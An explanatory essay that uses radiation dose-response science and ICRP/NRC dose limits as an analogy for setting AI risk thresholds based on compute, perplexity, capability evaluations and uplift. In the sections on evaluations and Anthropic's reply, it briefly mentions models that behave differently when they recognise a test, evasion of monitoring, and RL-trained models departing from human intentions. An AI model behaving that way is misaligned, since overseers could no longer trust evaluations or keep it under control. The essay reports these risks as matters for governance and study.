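# Setting AI Risk Thresholds When the Dose-Response Curve Is Unknown

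## The problem: drawing a line on a curve nobody can see

A safety threshold is a point on a scale, such as radiation dose or an AI system's abilities, beyond which a regulator or company imposes extra duties or a ban. Whoever sets the threshold ideally knows the *dose-response curve*, which relates the amount of exposure to the amount or probability of harm. Scientists can then use the curve to determine the harm at each exposure, and the public, through its regulators, can decide how much harm to accept. Without the curve, setting a threshold mixes these two tasks, because every proposed threshold rests on a guess about the harm just below it.

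AI regulators are in this second position. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Nobody knows how the probability of such harm grows as models become more capable. Radiation protection specialists have faced a narrower version of this problem for about seventy years. They know in detail what high doses do to people, but they have to write rules for low doses.

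### Dose, and two kinds of harm

Physicists measure the energy that the body absorbs from radiation in gray (1 gray is 1 joule per kilogram of tissue). The same energy does different amounts of damage depending on the type of radiation and the organ it reaches, so protection rules use the *sievert*, which weights the gray for both. American regulations use an older unit, the *rem*. One sievert is 100 rem, so 1 rem is 10 millisieverts (mSv). *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* (McLean, Adlen and colleagues, 2017) describes the weights as an expert consensus with subjective elements.

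The typical doses below give a sense of scale. Most come from *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation* (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003). The American average comes from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fact sheet.

| Exposure | mSv | rem |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight, New York to London | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Screening mammogram (dose to the breast) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Natural background, per year | 3 | 0.3 |
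| Average American, all sources, per year | 6.2 | 0.62 |
| Child's abdominal CT scan (dose to the stomach) | 25 | 2.5 |
| A year on the International Space Station | 170 | 17 |
| Mean dose in the main study of atomic-bomb survivors | 200 | 20 |

High doses of radiation injure people in a fairly predictable way. According to McLean and colleagues, a single whole-body dose above about 0.5 gray reduces blood formation over the following week and can cause reddened skin, hair loss and sterility. At 1 gray about one person in ten dies without good medical care, at 2.5 to 5 gray about half do, and above 15 gray everyone dies within five days. Specialists call these injuries *tissue reactions* or *deterministic effects*. They result from a substantial loss of cells, as the review *The impact of long-term low-dose ionizing radiation on human health* (2026) explains. They appear only above a certain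 dose and get worse as the dose rises.

By contrast, a larger dose makes cancer more probable but not more severe. Such effects are called *stochastic*, meaning random. McLean and colleagues give a widely accepted illustration of the risk. If 100 people each receive 100 mSv, about one of them will develop cancer from that dose at some point in life, while about 42 will develop cancer from other causes.

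For burns, a regulator can find the dose at which they begin, set the limit some margin below it, and be confident that nobody exposed to less than the limit gets burned. American law limits the dose to the skin in this way. For cancer, the method works only if there is a dose below which radiation causes none. In its 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC found no scientific consensus that such a dose exists. The division of harms into these two classes is not final either. Specialists long treated cataracts as a tissue reaction, but some research now suggests that they occur at random, as cancers do.

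### Four curves that meet at the top

Let *D* be the dose in millisieverts and *R* the extra lifetime risk of cancer. The illustration from McLean and colleagues, one extra cancer among 100 people at 100 mSv, gives a risk per millisievert of *a* = 1 in 10,000. At least four curves could describe the risk at low doses.

The *linear no-threshold model* (LNT) plots risk against dose as a straight line through zero: *R = a × D*. Half the dose carries half the risk, and only a dose of zero carries none. Brenner and colleagues argue from physics that a low dose sends only one or a few electron tracks through each cell nucleus, too far apart to act together, so a dose ten times lower damages a tenth as many cells, each in the same way.

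In a *threshold model*, there is no harm up to some dose *T*, and above it the risk is *R = a × (D − T)*. This would be true only if cells repaired all the damage below *T*, or if a single radiation track could not start a cancer.

*Hormesis* is the claim that something harmful in large doses is beneficial in small ones. One formula with this property is *R = a × D × (1 − 2e^(−D/c))*, where *c* sets how far the benefit extends. The risk is negative at low doses, crosses zero at about 0.7 × *c*, and then rises toward the straight line *R = a × D*. The proposed mechanism is that a little radiation activates DNA repair, antioxidants and immune responses that more than make up for the damage. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* (Jafarian-Dehkordi and Hoeschen, 2025) reports some experiments that support parts of this and others that found no protection or mild harm.

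The fourth curve is steeper at low doses than at high ones: *R = a × D + s × (1 − e^(−D/k))*. Here *s* is the share of people who are exceptionally sensitive, and *k* sets how small a dose makes them ill. Once nearly all of them have developed cancer, a higher dose adds only the ordinary risk that everyone else faces. Brenner and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which 0.25 percent of women are extremely sensitive to radiation-induced breast cancer, but note that nobody has found a group large and sensitive enough to produce the effect in real data.

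The next table gives the extra cancers among 10,000 people under each formula, with *T* and *k* at 10 mSv, *c* at 20 mSv and *s* at 0.25 percent. These constants are illustrative, not estimates.

| Dose to each person | Linear | Threshold | Hormetic | Steeper at low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,025 |
| 50 mSv | 50 | 40 | 42 | 75 |
| 10 mSv | 10 | 0 | −2 | 26 |
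| 1 mSv | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 3.4 |

At 1,000 mSv the four models' risk estimates lie within 4 percent of one another, too close for a study of cancer cases to tell them apart. At 1 mSv the linear model and the one that rises steeply at low doses predict extra cancers, the threshold model predicts no effect, and the hormetic model predicts fewer cancers. If a regulator makes the political decision to tolerate an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, the dose limit would be about 0.3 mSv under the steep model, 1 mSv under the linear model, 11 mSv under the threshold model and about 15 mSv under the hormetic model, a fifty-fold range.

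Real data leave a similar freedom. Brenner and colleagues draw five shapes, these four and one that bends gently upward from zero, and say that all of them could in principle fit what epidemiologists have measured at higher doses. Kino (2020), in *The prospective mathematical idea satisfying both radiation hormesis under low radiation doses*, built a curve on which risk is proportional to dose from 750 mSv upward and radiation is still beneficial up to about 225 mSv. That is a demonstration in algebra and no evidence that bodies behave so. It does show how little the top of a curve constrains the bottom. (Decades of research at low doses have narrowed the choice without settling it.)

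The straight line is often described as the cautious choice. It does assume more risk at low doses than the threshold and hormetic curves, but it understates the risk if the true curve is steep there. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice single doses of a chemical carcinogen, then treated some of them with a second agent that promotes tumours. The shape of the curve depended on the second agent. In mice that got it, a dose 30 times lower had an effect only 3 times smaller, so a straight line from the high doses would have understated the risk of very low ones tenfold or more. In mice that didn't, the curve bent the other way, because only doses large enough to ulcerate the skin produced a rapid crop of tumours.

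The choice of curve also determines whether it makes sense to add doses up across people. Regulators measure the total in *person-rem*, so 10 people who receive 1 rem each receive 10 person-rem in total. On the straight line, 1,000 person-rem means one expected cancer, whether 100 people receive 10 rem each or 10,000 people receive 0.1 rem each. Under the threshold model in the table, the expected number of cancers is 0.9 in the first group and zero in the second. Whether a very small dose to a very large population is a public health problem therefore depends on which curve is assumed.

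### How radiation regulators proceed without the curve

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose recommended limits most countries have put into law. Its system is based on three principles, which it reaffirmed in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*. *Justification* means that any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. *Limitation* means that no individual's total dose from regulated sources, excluding patients' medical exposures, should exceed a fixed *dose limit*, whatever the cost of compliance. *Optimisation* means that, even below the limit, operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable, taking into account economic and societal factors" (ALARA).

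The third principle makes sense only in light of the dose-response curves. If everyone knew that radiation caused no cancer below some dose, a limit at that dose would be enough, and spending on further reductions would be wasted. On the linear assumption, a dose just under the limit is only slightly less dangerous than one just over it, so there is a reason to keep reducing doses below the limit, and where to stop depends on what "reasonably" means.

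The U.S. federal regulation *Occupational Dose Limits* allows a worker at a licensed facility up to 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, with a separate limit of 50 rem for the skin. For individual members of the public, the limit is 0.1 rem (1 mSv) a year from the licensed operation. The average American receives about six times that amount, mostly from natural background and medical sources, which the limit excludes. Science alone did not determine these limits. Around 1990 the ICRP lowered its own recommendation for workers to an average of 2 rem a year, and the NRC considered the change but kept 5.

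The American version of the system is now under revision. In July, McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, that the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep the dose limits. A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, with specified precautions that become stricter as doses near the limit. The commission kept the straight line as the basis of its rules because it found no accepted alternative that was ready for use. It objected that, in practice, ALARA led to demands for ever lower doses with no reasonable stopping point. The change was still pending in late August, when Brumfiel (2026) covered it for NPR in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

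### Three places to draw a line for AI

Thresholds for AI differ mainly in what they measure. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A *compute threshold* is a line set at a certain amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. A general-purpose model trained with more than that counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has to meet stricter requirements. The great advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate the amount of computation before training begins. But it is a crude guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

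A *capability threshold* is a line defined by what a model can do. The AI company Anthropic adopted an early example in 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which pairs particular capabilities with safety measures. Under this kind of rule, the developer must test the model and, if it has crossed the threshold, cannot go ahead with training or release until the matching safeguards are in place.

A *risk threshold* limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. Like the public dose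 limit, such a rule counts only *marginal risk*, the risk an AI system adds to what would exist without it. In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues could find no leading AI company with clear limits of this sort.

Compute and capability thresholds are set on the scale of exposure and risk thresholds on the scale of harm, so converting one to the other requires a dose-response curve. Koessler and colleagues want regulators or companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then work out the capabilities at which a model would exceed it, and use those capabilities in daily decisions. The order is sensible, but the second step produced four different answers for a risk of 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues call present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

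### Capability as dose

The comparison with radiation treats the capability of AI systems, together with how widely people use them, as the dose, and the resulting harm as the response. How widely people use them counts toward the dose for the same reason that regulators count person-rem: a modest capability used by a billion people may do more damage than a great one used by a few, or it may do none, depending on the shape of the curve. The comparison is an untested hypothesis. AI capability does not yet have an agreed unit or a well-measured upper end, as radiation does, and some AI harms may not follow any curve of this family.

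Whether or not the comparison holds, the steps in setting a threshold come in much the same order. The first is to choose what to measure as the dose. The second is to establish what the data can show about harm, where they stop, and which harms are likely to begin at a definite point, as burns do, and which are likely to become gradually more probable. Someone then has to adopt a working assumption about what happens beyond the data before a regulator can set a ceiling, decide how far below it to push the dose, and estimate the burden of that precaution. The last step is to write the rule so that later evidence can raise or lower the threshold.

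## Choosing what to measure as the "dose" of AI

A regulator has to set the limit on something measurable and trust that danger rises and falls with it, because no one can measure danger directly.

A good measure meets four criteria. First, a model with a higher reading is more dangerous. Second, developers and regulators can know the reading before they decide whether to train or release the model. Third, a developer cannot easily lower the reading without lowering the danger. Fourth, a number written into law today will represent about the same danger in five years. No measure of AI meets all four criteria, and neither did the first measures of radiation.

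### How radiation dose became a weighted measure

Early X-ray doctors used the amount of radiation that turned skin red as their unit of exposure. This unit tracked burns well but was useless for cancer, which appears years later. In 1928 physicists agreed on the roentgen, a unit based on the electric charge that radiation frees in air. Instruments could measure it immediately, and laboratories could check one another's readings. In the 1950s physicists added a unit for absorbed dose, the forerunner of the gray, because tissue and air absorb different amounts of radiation.

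To get from absorbed dose to sieverts, the ICRP applies two weights. The first, *w_R*, depends on the type of radiation and is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles. The second, *w_T*, is each organ's share of the total harm when the whole body receives an even dose. In the ICRP's 2007 recommendations it is 0.12 for the lungs and 0.04 for the thyroid, and the weights of all the organs add up to 1. The *effective dose* is the sum over organs and radiation types:

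*E = Σ w_T × w_R × D*

where *D* is the absorbed dose to the organ. One milligray of alpha particles to the lungs gives 0.12 × 20 × 1 = 2.4 mSv. One milligray of gamma rays to the thyroid gives 0.04 mSv, sixty times less for the same energy per kilogram.

These weights required a great deal of evidence. Biologists compared types of radiation in cells and animals. For the organ weights, researchers reconstructed the doses of atomic-bomb survivors and counted their cancers for decades. The ICRP then had to make value judgements about how much worse a fatal cancer is than a curable one and how to count lost years of life. The effective dose also relies on a guess that the dose-response curve is linear, since adding a lung dose to a thyroid dose makes sense only if each millisievert adds the same risk whatever the total.

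The ICRP has also changed the weights, giving the breast 0.15 in 1977, 0.05 in 1990 and 0.12 in 2007. The same mammogram, delivering 3 mSv to the breast, therefore counted as 0.45 mSv, then 0.15, then 0.36. Old records stayed usable because anyone who had the organ dose could apply the new weights.

An "effective capability" for AI would weight a model's skill at hacking, biology or persuasion by how much harm each skill leads to. Nobody has the counts of harm needed to derive these weights. Today's measures are closer to the roentgen. An instrument or a test can measure them, but their relation to harm is still uncertain.

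### Training compute

A model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider may contest that presumption, and the European Commission may also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. The state threshold may spread, since OpenAI proposed in June to write recent state laws into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

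Compute passes the timing test. It is also fairly hard to hide, since a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Several proposals for international AI agreements rely on this and would verify limits by tracking chips.

The main weakness of compute as a measure is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. If the amount needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C / r^t* after *t* years. The table applies this formula to a capability that initially requires exactly the EU's threshold.

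| Years later | Operations needed if *r* = 3 | Operations needed if *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer can reach that capability two years later with a ninth of the computation, far below the threshold. The real rate may be faster. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a trend in capability and data on training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of more computation. It estimates that the same capability needs about six times less compute each year. Such estimates are sensitive to the choice of models, because a wasteful early model makes its successors look efficient. The rate for one dangerous skill could also differ considerably from the average.

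*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes the later stages of training and considers it bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the very largest models may still exceed 10^26. In that case, a threshold of 10^26 would catch the top few models and miss others close behind.

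McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At Epoch AI's rate, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train models with 10^25 operations, and a model that would have led the field when the EU wrote its law may now be unremarkable.

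The count also leaves out computation at the time of use. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is *1 − 0.99^n*, which is about 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300, with no change in training compute. Hacking suits repeated attempts better than most tasks do, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. The effect varies too much between tasks for a single rate to convert compute at use into training compute.

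### Perplexity: the proposal from OpenAI

On November 22, 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that allows for better algorithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the methods of modern AI mostly harness one underlying process, which is training a model to predict a very large body of text. How well it predicts should therefore show how far it has come. The score is easy to define. A model reads text that it has not seen before, in fragments called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p_i* is the probability it gave to the *i*-th token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

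*loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i*, and *perplexity = e^loss*.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in figures OpenAI published, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and the company's latest models have losses below 0.8. Pachocki calls this loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

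Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but says he does not know what they will be.

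Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but passing each one would require proof of sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but name no first limit, no body to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

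Perplexity captures algorithmic improvements that compute misses, because a better algorithm lowers the loss for the same amount of computation. But a given loss still has to be translated into a level of danger, and nobody knows what a model with a loss of 0.69 would allow a criminal to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

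Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens. If the terms *−ln p_i* for a passage add up to 90, the loss is 0.90 over 100 tokens and 0.72 over 125. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this effect, and a shared set of test texts would solve most of the remaining problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect a competent third party to manage that fairly easily.

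### Anthropic's reply

Companies train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining* it learns to predict text, and in *reinforcement learning* (RL) it practises tasks such as coding and mathematics and receives rewards for success. Anthropic's chief science officer answered Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it covers only pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal reports these figures:

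| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees some minimum capability, but a high loss does not rule out high capability. This is a serious defect in a safety limit, which is supposed to give assurance about the models it permits.

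The capability scores come from a competitor's internal index, but public evidence agrees with them. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that in April 2024, partway through that period, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast as before. At about the same time, developers turned to RL and to models that reason at length before answering. Perplexity alone would have shown very little progress at OpenAI in those years. The loss has fallen steeply again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

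Kaplan's second objection is that a company could adjust training to worsen a model's loss at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with a legitimate purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, where it may be unclear what counts as cheating. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

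The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" and, as Larsen and colleagues note, listed advances outside pretraining among his proposal's weaknesses. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues would welcome a perplexity limit even on its own, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They worry most that companies would keep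 discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and that anyone who stole those algorithms, or any company that broke the agreement, could then advance very quickly.

### Capability evaluations

Testing what a model can do seems more direct. In a capability evaluation, testers give the finished model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and count its successes. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a September post by OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks on the company's behalf for mandatory national rules based on capability. Evaluation results reflect the effects of RL and better algorithms, and testers can include computation at the time of use by allowing the model many attempts. The results come too late to inform decisions about training, which the company has already paid for, but usually early enough to inform the decision about release.

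A single test does not stay useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Legitimate scores cannot go much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Near that ceiling, the exam no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. A threshold of 90 percent might have sounded demanding in 2020, but almost every leading model would meet it now.

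Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, so that new, harder tests extend the same scale. Like effective dose, it is a weighted measure, but its weights depend on how hard the tests are for models, whereas the ICRP based its weights on harm. A model could gain ten points by getting better at either mathematics or designing viruses. Separate scores for each dangerous skill are more useful for a safety threshold, and there is a precedent in radiation rules, which set a separate limit for skin.

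Evaluations are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. Testers can also underestimate a model because they lack the skill or time to bring out its full capabilities, and a company that hopes to stay below a threshold has little reason to try harder.

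### Uplift and extent of use

Capability is still an indirect measure of harm, because a person has to use the model for something. *Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing how well one group does with the model and another does with only ordinary tools. Of all the candidate measures, uplift is the closest to harm, because it excludes what people could have done anyway. It is also the slowest and most expensive to measure, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a trial ends. For the gravest harms, researchers have to use harmless stand-in tasks.

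Uplift measurements can also drift, because the tools available to the comparison group change. Suppose people succeed at a dangerous task 5 percent of the time without AI and 15 percent of the time with a new model, an uplift of 10 percentage points. A year later, a free model also raises the success rate to 15 percent. If the comparison group in the next trial may use that free model, a newer model that raises the rate to 17 percent shows an uplift of only 2 points, even though the total risk is higher than before. A rule based on uplift therefore has to state what the comparison group may use, and it needs a fixed baseline alongside the current one.

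Extent of use is the counterpart of person-rem in radiation. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider the number of users when it decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, and it presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But a student who wants help with an essay counts the same in a tally of users as an autonomous agent with access to a power company's network. The number of users is also known only after release, although a company can control it in advance by limiting access. Nobody has a reliable count for models that anyone can download.

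Public user numbers also don't capture what happens inside the companies, where a model may do a great deal of work before any customer sees it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Outsiders can verify such figures only with the company's permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but redacted most of the supporting evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help its competitors. Radiation inspectors can take readings with their own instruments, and AI regulators will need something similar,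 such as the auditors inside companies proposed by Kaplan and by Larsen and colleagues.

### What each measure is fit for

The measures become available at different points in a model's life, which largely determines the job each can do.

| Measure | When it is known | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | First filter: which models to report and test |
| Perplexity | During and after pretraining | Early warning of a jump in general ability |
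| Capability evaluations | After training, before release | Trigger for safeguards |
| Uplift | Months after testers gain access | Basis for judging how much risk a capability adds |
| Extent of use | After release, or in advance if access is limited | Scaling a risk per user up to a total |

A first filter can be crude if it errs toward catching too many models, because a false alarm leads only to a round of testing. This favours a compute threshold of 10^25 over 10^26, with a schedule for lowering it and a way for regulators to include capable models that fall below it. A trigger for safeguards has to be more accurate, because an error could delay a useful product or allow the release of a dangerous one. Separate evaluations of each dangerous skill are the best available trigger, provided that testers outside the company can repeat them.

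Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires both uplift and extent of use, just as calculating a collective dose requires both the dose per person and the number of people. Neither measure is yet precise enough to base a numerical limit on alone. Meanwhile, regulators can require companies to keep the underlying records, including operations used, test transcripts and trial data, so that a better index can later be applied to today's models.

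## What seventy years of low-dose research could and could not settle

Once regulators have a measure of dose, they need to find out how much harm each dose does. Radiation researchers were unusually well placed to do this because they had a unit that tracks harm fairly well, instruments to measure it, and a large population of atomic-bomb survivors whose doses ranged from almost nothing to nearly lethal. Yet seventy years later, mainly for statistical reasons, the standard estimate of the cancer risk at 100 mSv is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, and specialists still dispute whether 10 mSv carries any risk at all.

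### Why the signal disappears

Suppose researchers compare *N* people who each received a dose *D* with *N* similar people who received none. Let *p* be the lifetime probability of cancer without the radiation and *a* the extra probability per millisievert. On average the exposed group will have *N × a × D* extra cancers. But background cancers also vary by chance, and the difference between the two groups typically strays from its expected value by about *√(2Np(1 − p))*. To have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the researchers need the extra cancers to be about 2.8 times as large as this random variation. That gives

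*N = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) / (a × D)²*

The table uses the figures from earlier, a background risk of 42 percent and an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 per millisievert.

| Dose to each exposed person | Extra cancers per 10,000 people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 1,000 | 380 |
| 100 mSv | 100 | 38,000 |
| 10 mSv | 10 | 3.8 million |
| 1 mSv | 1 | 380 million |

Because the dose is squared, studying a dose ten times lower requires a hundred times as many people. Brenner and colleagues give an example with rounder numbers, in which a study that needs 500 people at 1,000 mSv needs 50,000 at 100 mSv and about 5 million at 10 mSv. At 1 mSv, the annual limit for the public, each group would have to be larger than the population of the United States, and researchers would have to follow everyone for life.

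Childhood cancer is rare, so a small number of extra cases stands out against the background rate. Brenner and colleagues cite British data on X-rays of pregnant women between 1958 and 1961, when the average dose to the fetus was about 6 mSv. The exposed children had 23 percent higher odds of dying of cancer in childhood (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 48 percent). This is among the lowest doses with direct evidence of harm in people, but that evidence has also been disputed. Wakeford and Laurier (2025) note in *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* that only one of 1,292 survivors irradiated in the womb died of cancer in childhood, far fewer than the X-ray studies implied. The higher doses from the bombs may have killed damaged cells before they could become cancerous, in which case the risk to unborn children would rise with dose and then fall.

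Larger samples reduce chance variation but not bias. Suppose smoking adds 15 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, and 21 percent of the exposed group smoke compared with 20 percent of the unexposed group. This difference in smoking alone would cause 15 extra cancers per 10,000 exposed people, more than the 10 that the linear model predicts from a dose of 10 mSv. In 2015 John Boice, then president of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, argued that chance variation and bias both kept epidemiology from providing convincing evidence at low doses. The critique *Epidemiology Without Biology* (2016) quotes his statement and calls this line of argument a "nondetectability mantra".

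### The atomic-bomb survivors

The most important evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed 120,321 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950, including some who were not in the cities when the bombs fell. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) reports that the study has lost track of only 0.07 percent of them. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from location, posture and shielding, using tests in Nevada that measured how much radiation passes through Japanese-style wooden houses. About 80 percent of the group received less than 100 mGy (for gamma rays, the same number of millisieverts), and 2 percent received 1,000 mGy or more.

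Researchers usually report the result as an *excess relative risk*, the proportion by which radiation raises a person's existing risk. For someone exposed at age 30 who reaches 70, Kamiya and colleagues give an excess relative risk per gray of 0.47 for developing a solid cancer and 0.42 for dying of one, meaning that 1 gray raises these risks by 47 and 42 percent. In the analyses that produced these figures, a straight line described both risks well over the full range of doses. Leukaemia risk follows a curve that gets steeper as the dose rises.

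These estimates are based on surprisingly few deaths. McLean and colleagues report that 50,620 members of the group had died by 2003, 10,929 of them from solid cancers. Radiation caused about 525 of those cancer deaths and about 105 of the 318 leukaemia deaths. Worldwide dose limits are therefore based largely on about 630 deaths, a number researchers inferred statistically without being able to tell which individual deaths radiation caused.

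At low doses, the results depend on how researchers group the survivors. Brenner and colleagues report significantly higher cancer mortality among survivors who received 5 to 125 mSv, with an average of 34 mSv, than among those who received less than 5. The two lowest dose groups did not show a significant increase on their own. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* (2025) describes a later analysis that separated the sexes. Women showed a significant increase in cancer from 125 to 175 mGy but not from 20 to 125, and men showed no significant increase in any group below 300 mGy. Wakeford and Laurier note that researchers could detect an increase when they fitted a single slope to both sexes between 0 and 100 mGy. These results are compatible because an increase is harder to detect when the survivors are divided into smaller groups.

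Even the direction in which the curve appears to bend has changed. In 2003 Brenner and colleagues thought the survivors' data looked steeper at low doses than at high ones, so that a straight line would understate the risk there. Kamiya and colleagues now report signs that the curve is flatter at low doses. Nobody knows why, but a likely reason is that different cancers follow different curves. A straight line is adequate for most organs, but the data for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, fit a threshold of 0.63 gray, and the data for oesophageal cancer fit a curve that rises with the square of the dose. The curve for "all solid cancers" combines these, so its shape can change as the survivors age and develop different cancers.

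The estimated slope has changed as well. According to Wakeford and Laurier, the ICRP raised its estimate of fatal cancer risk from about 1 percent per sievert in 1977 to about 5 percent in 1990, after longer follow-up of the survivors and a revision of their doses. The increase led the ICRP to lower its recommended limits.

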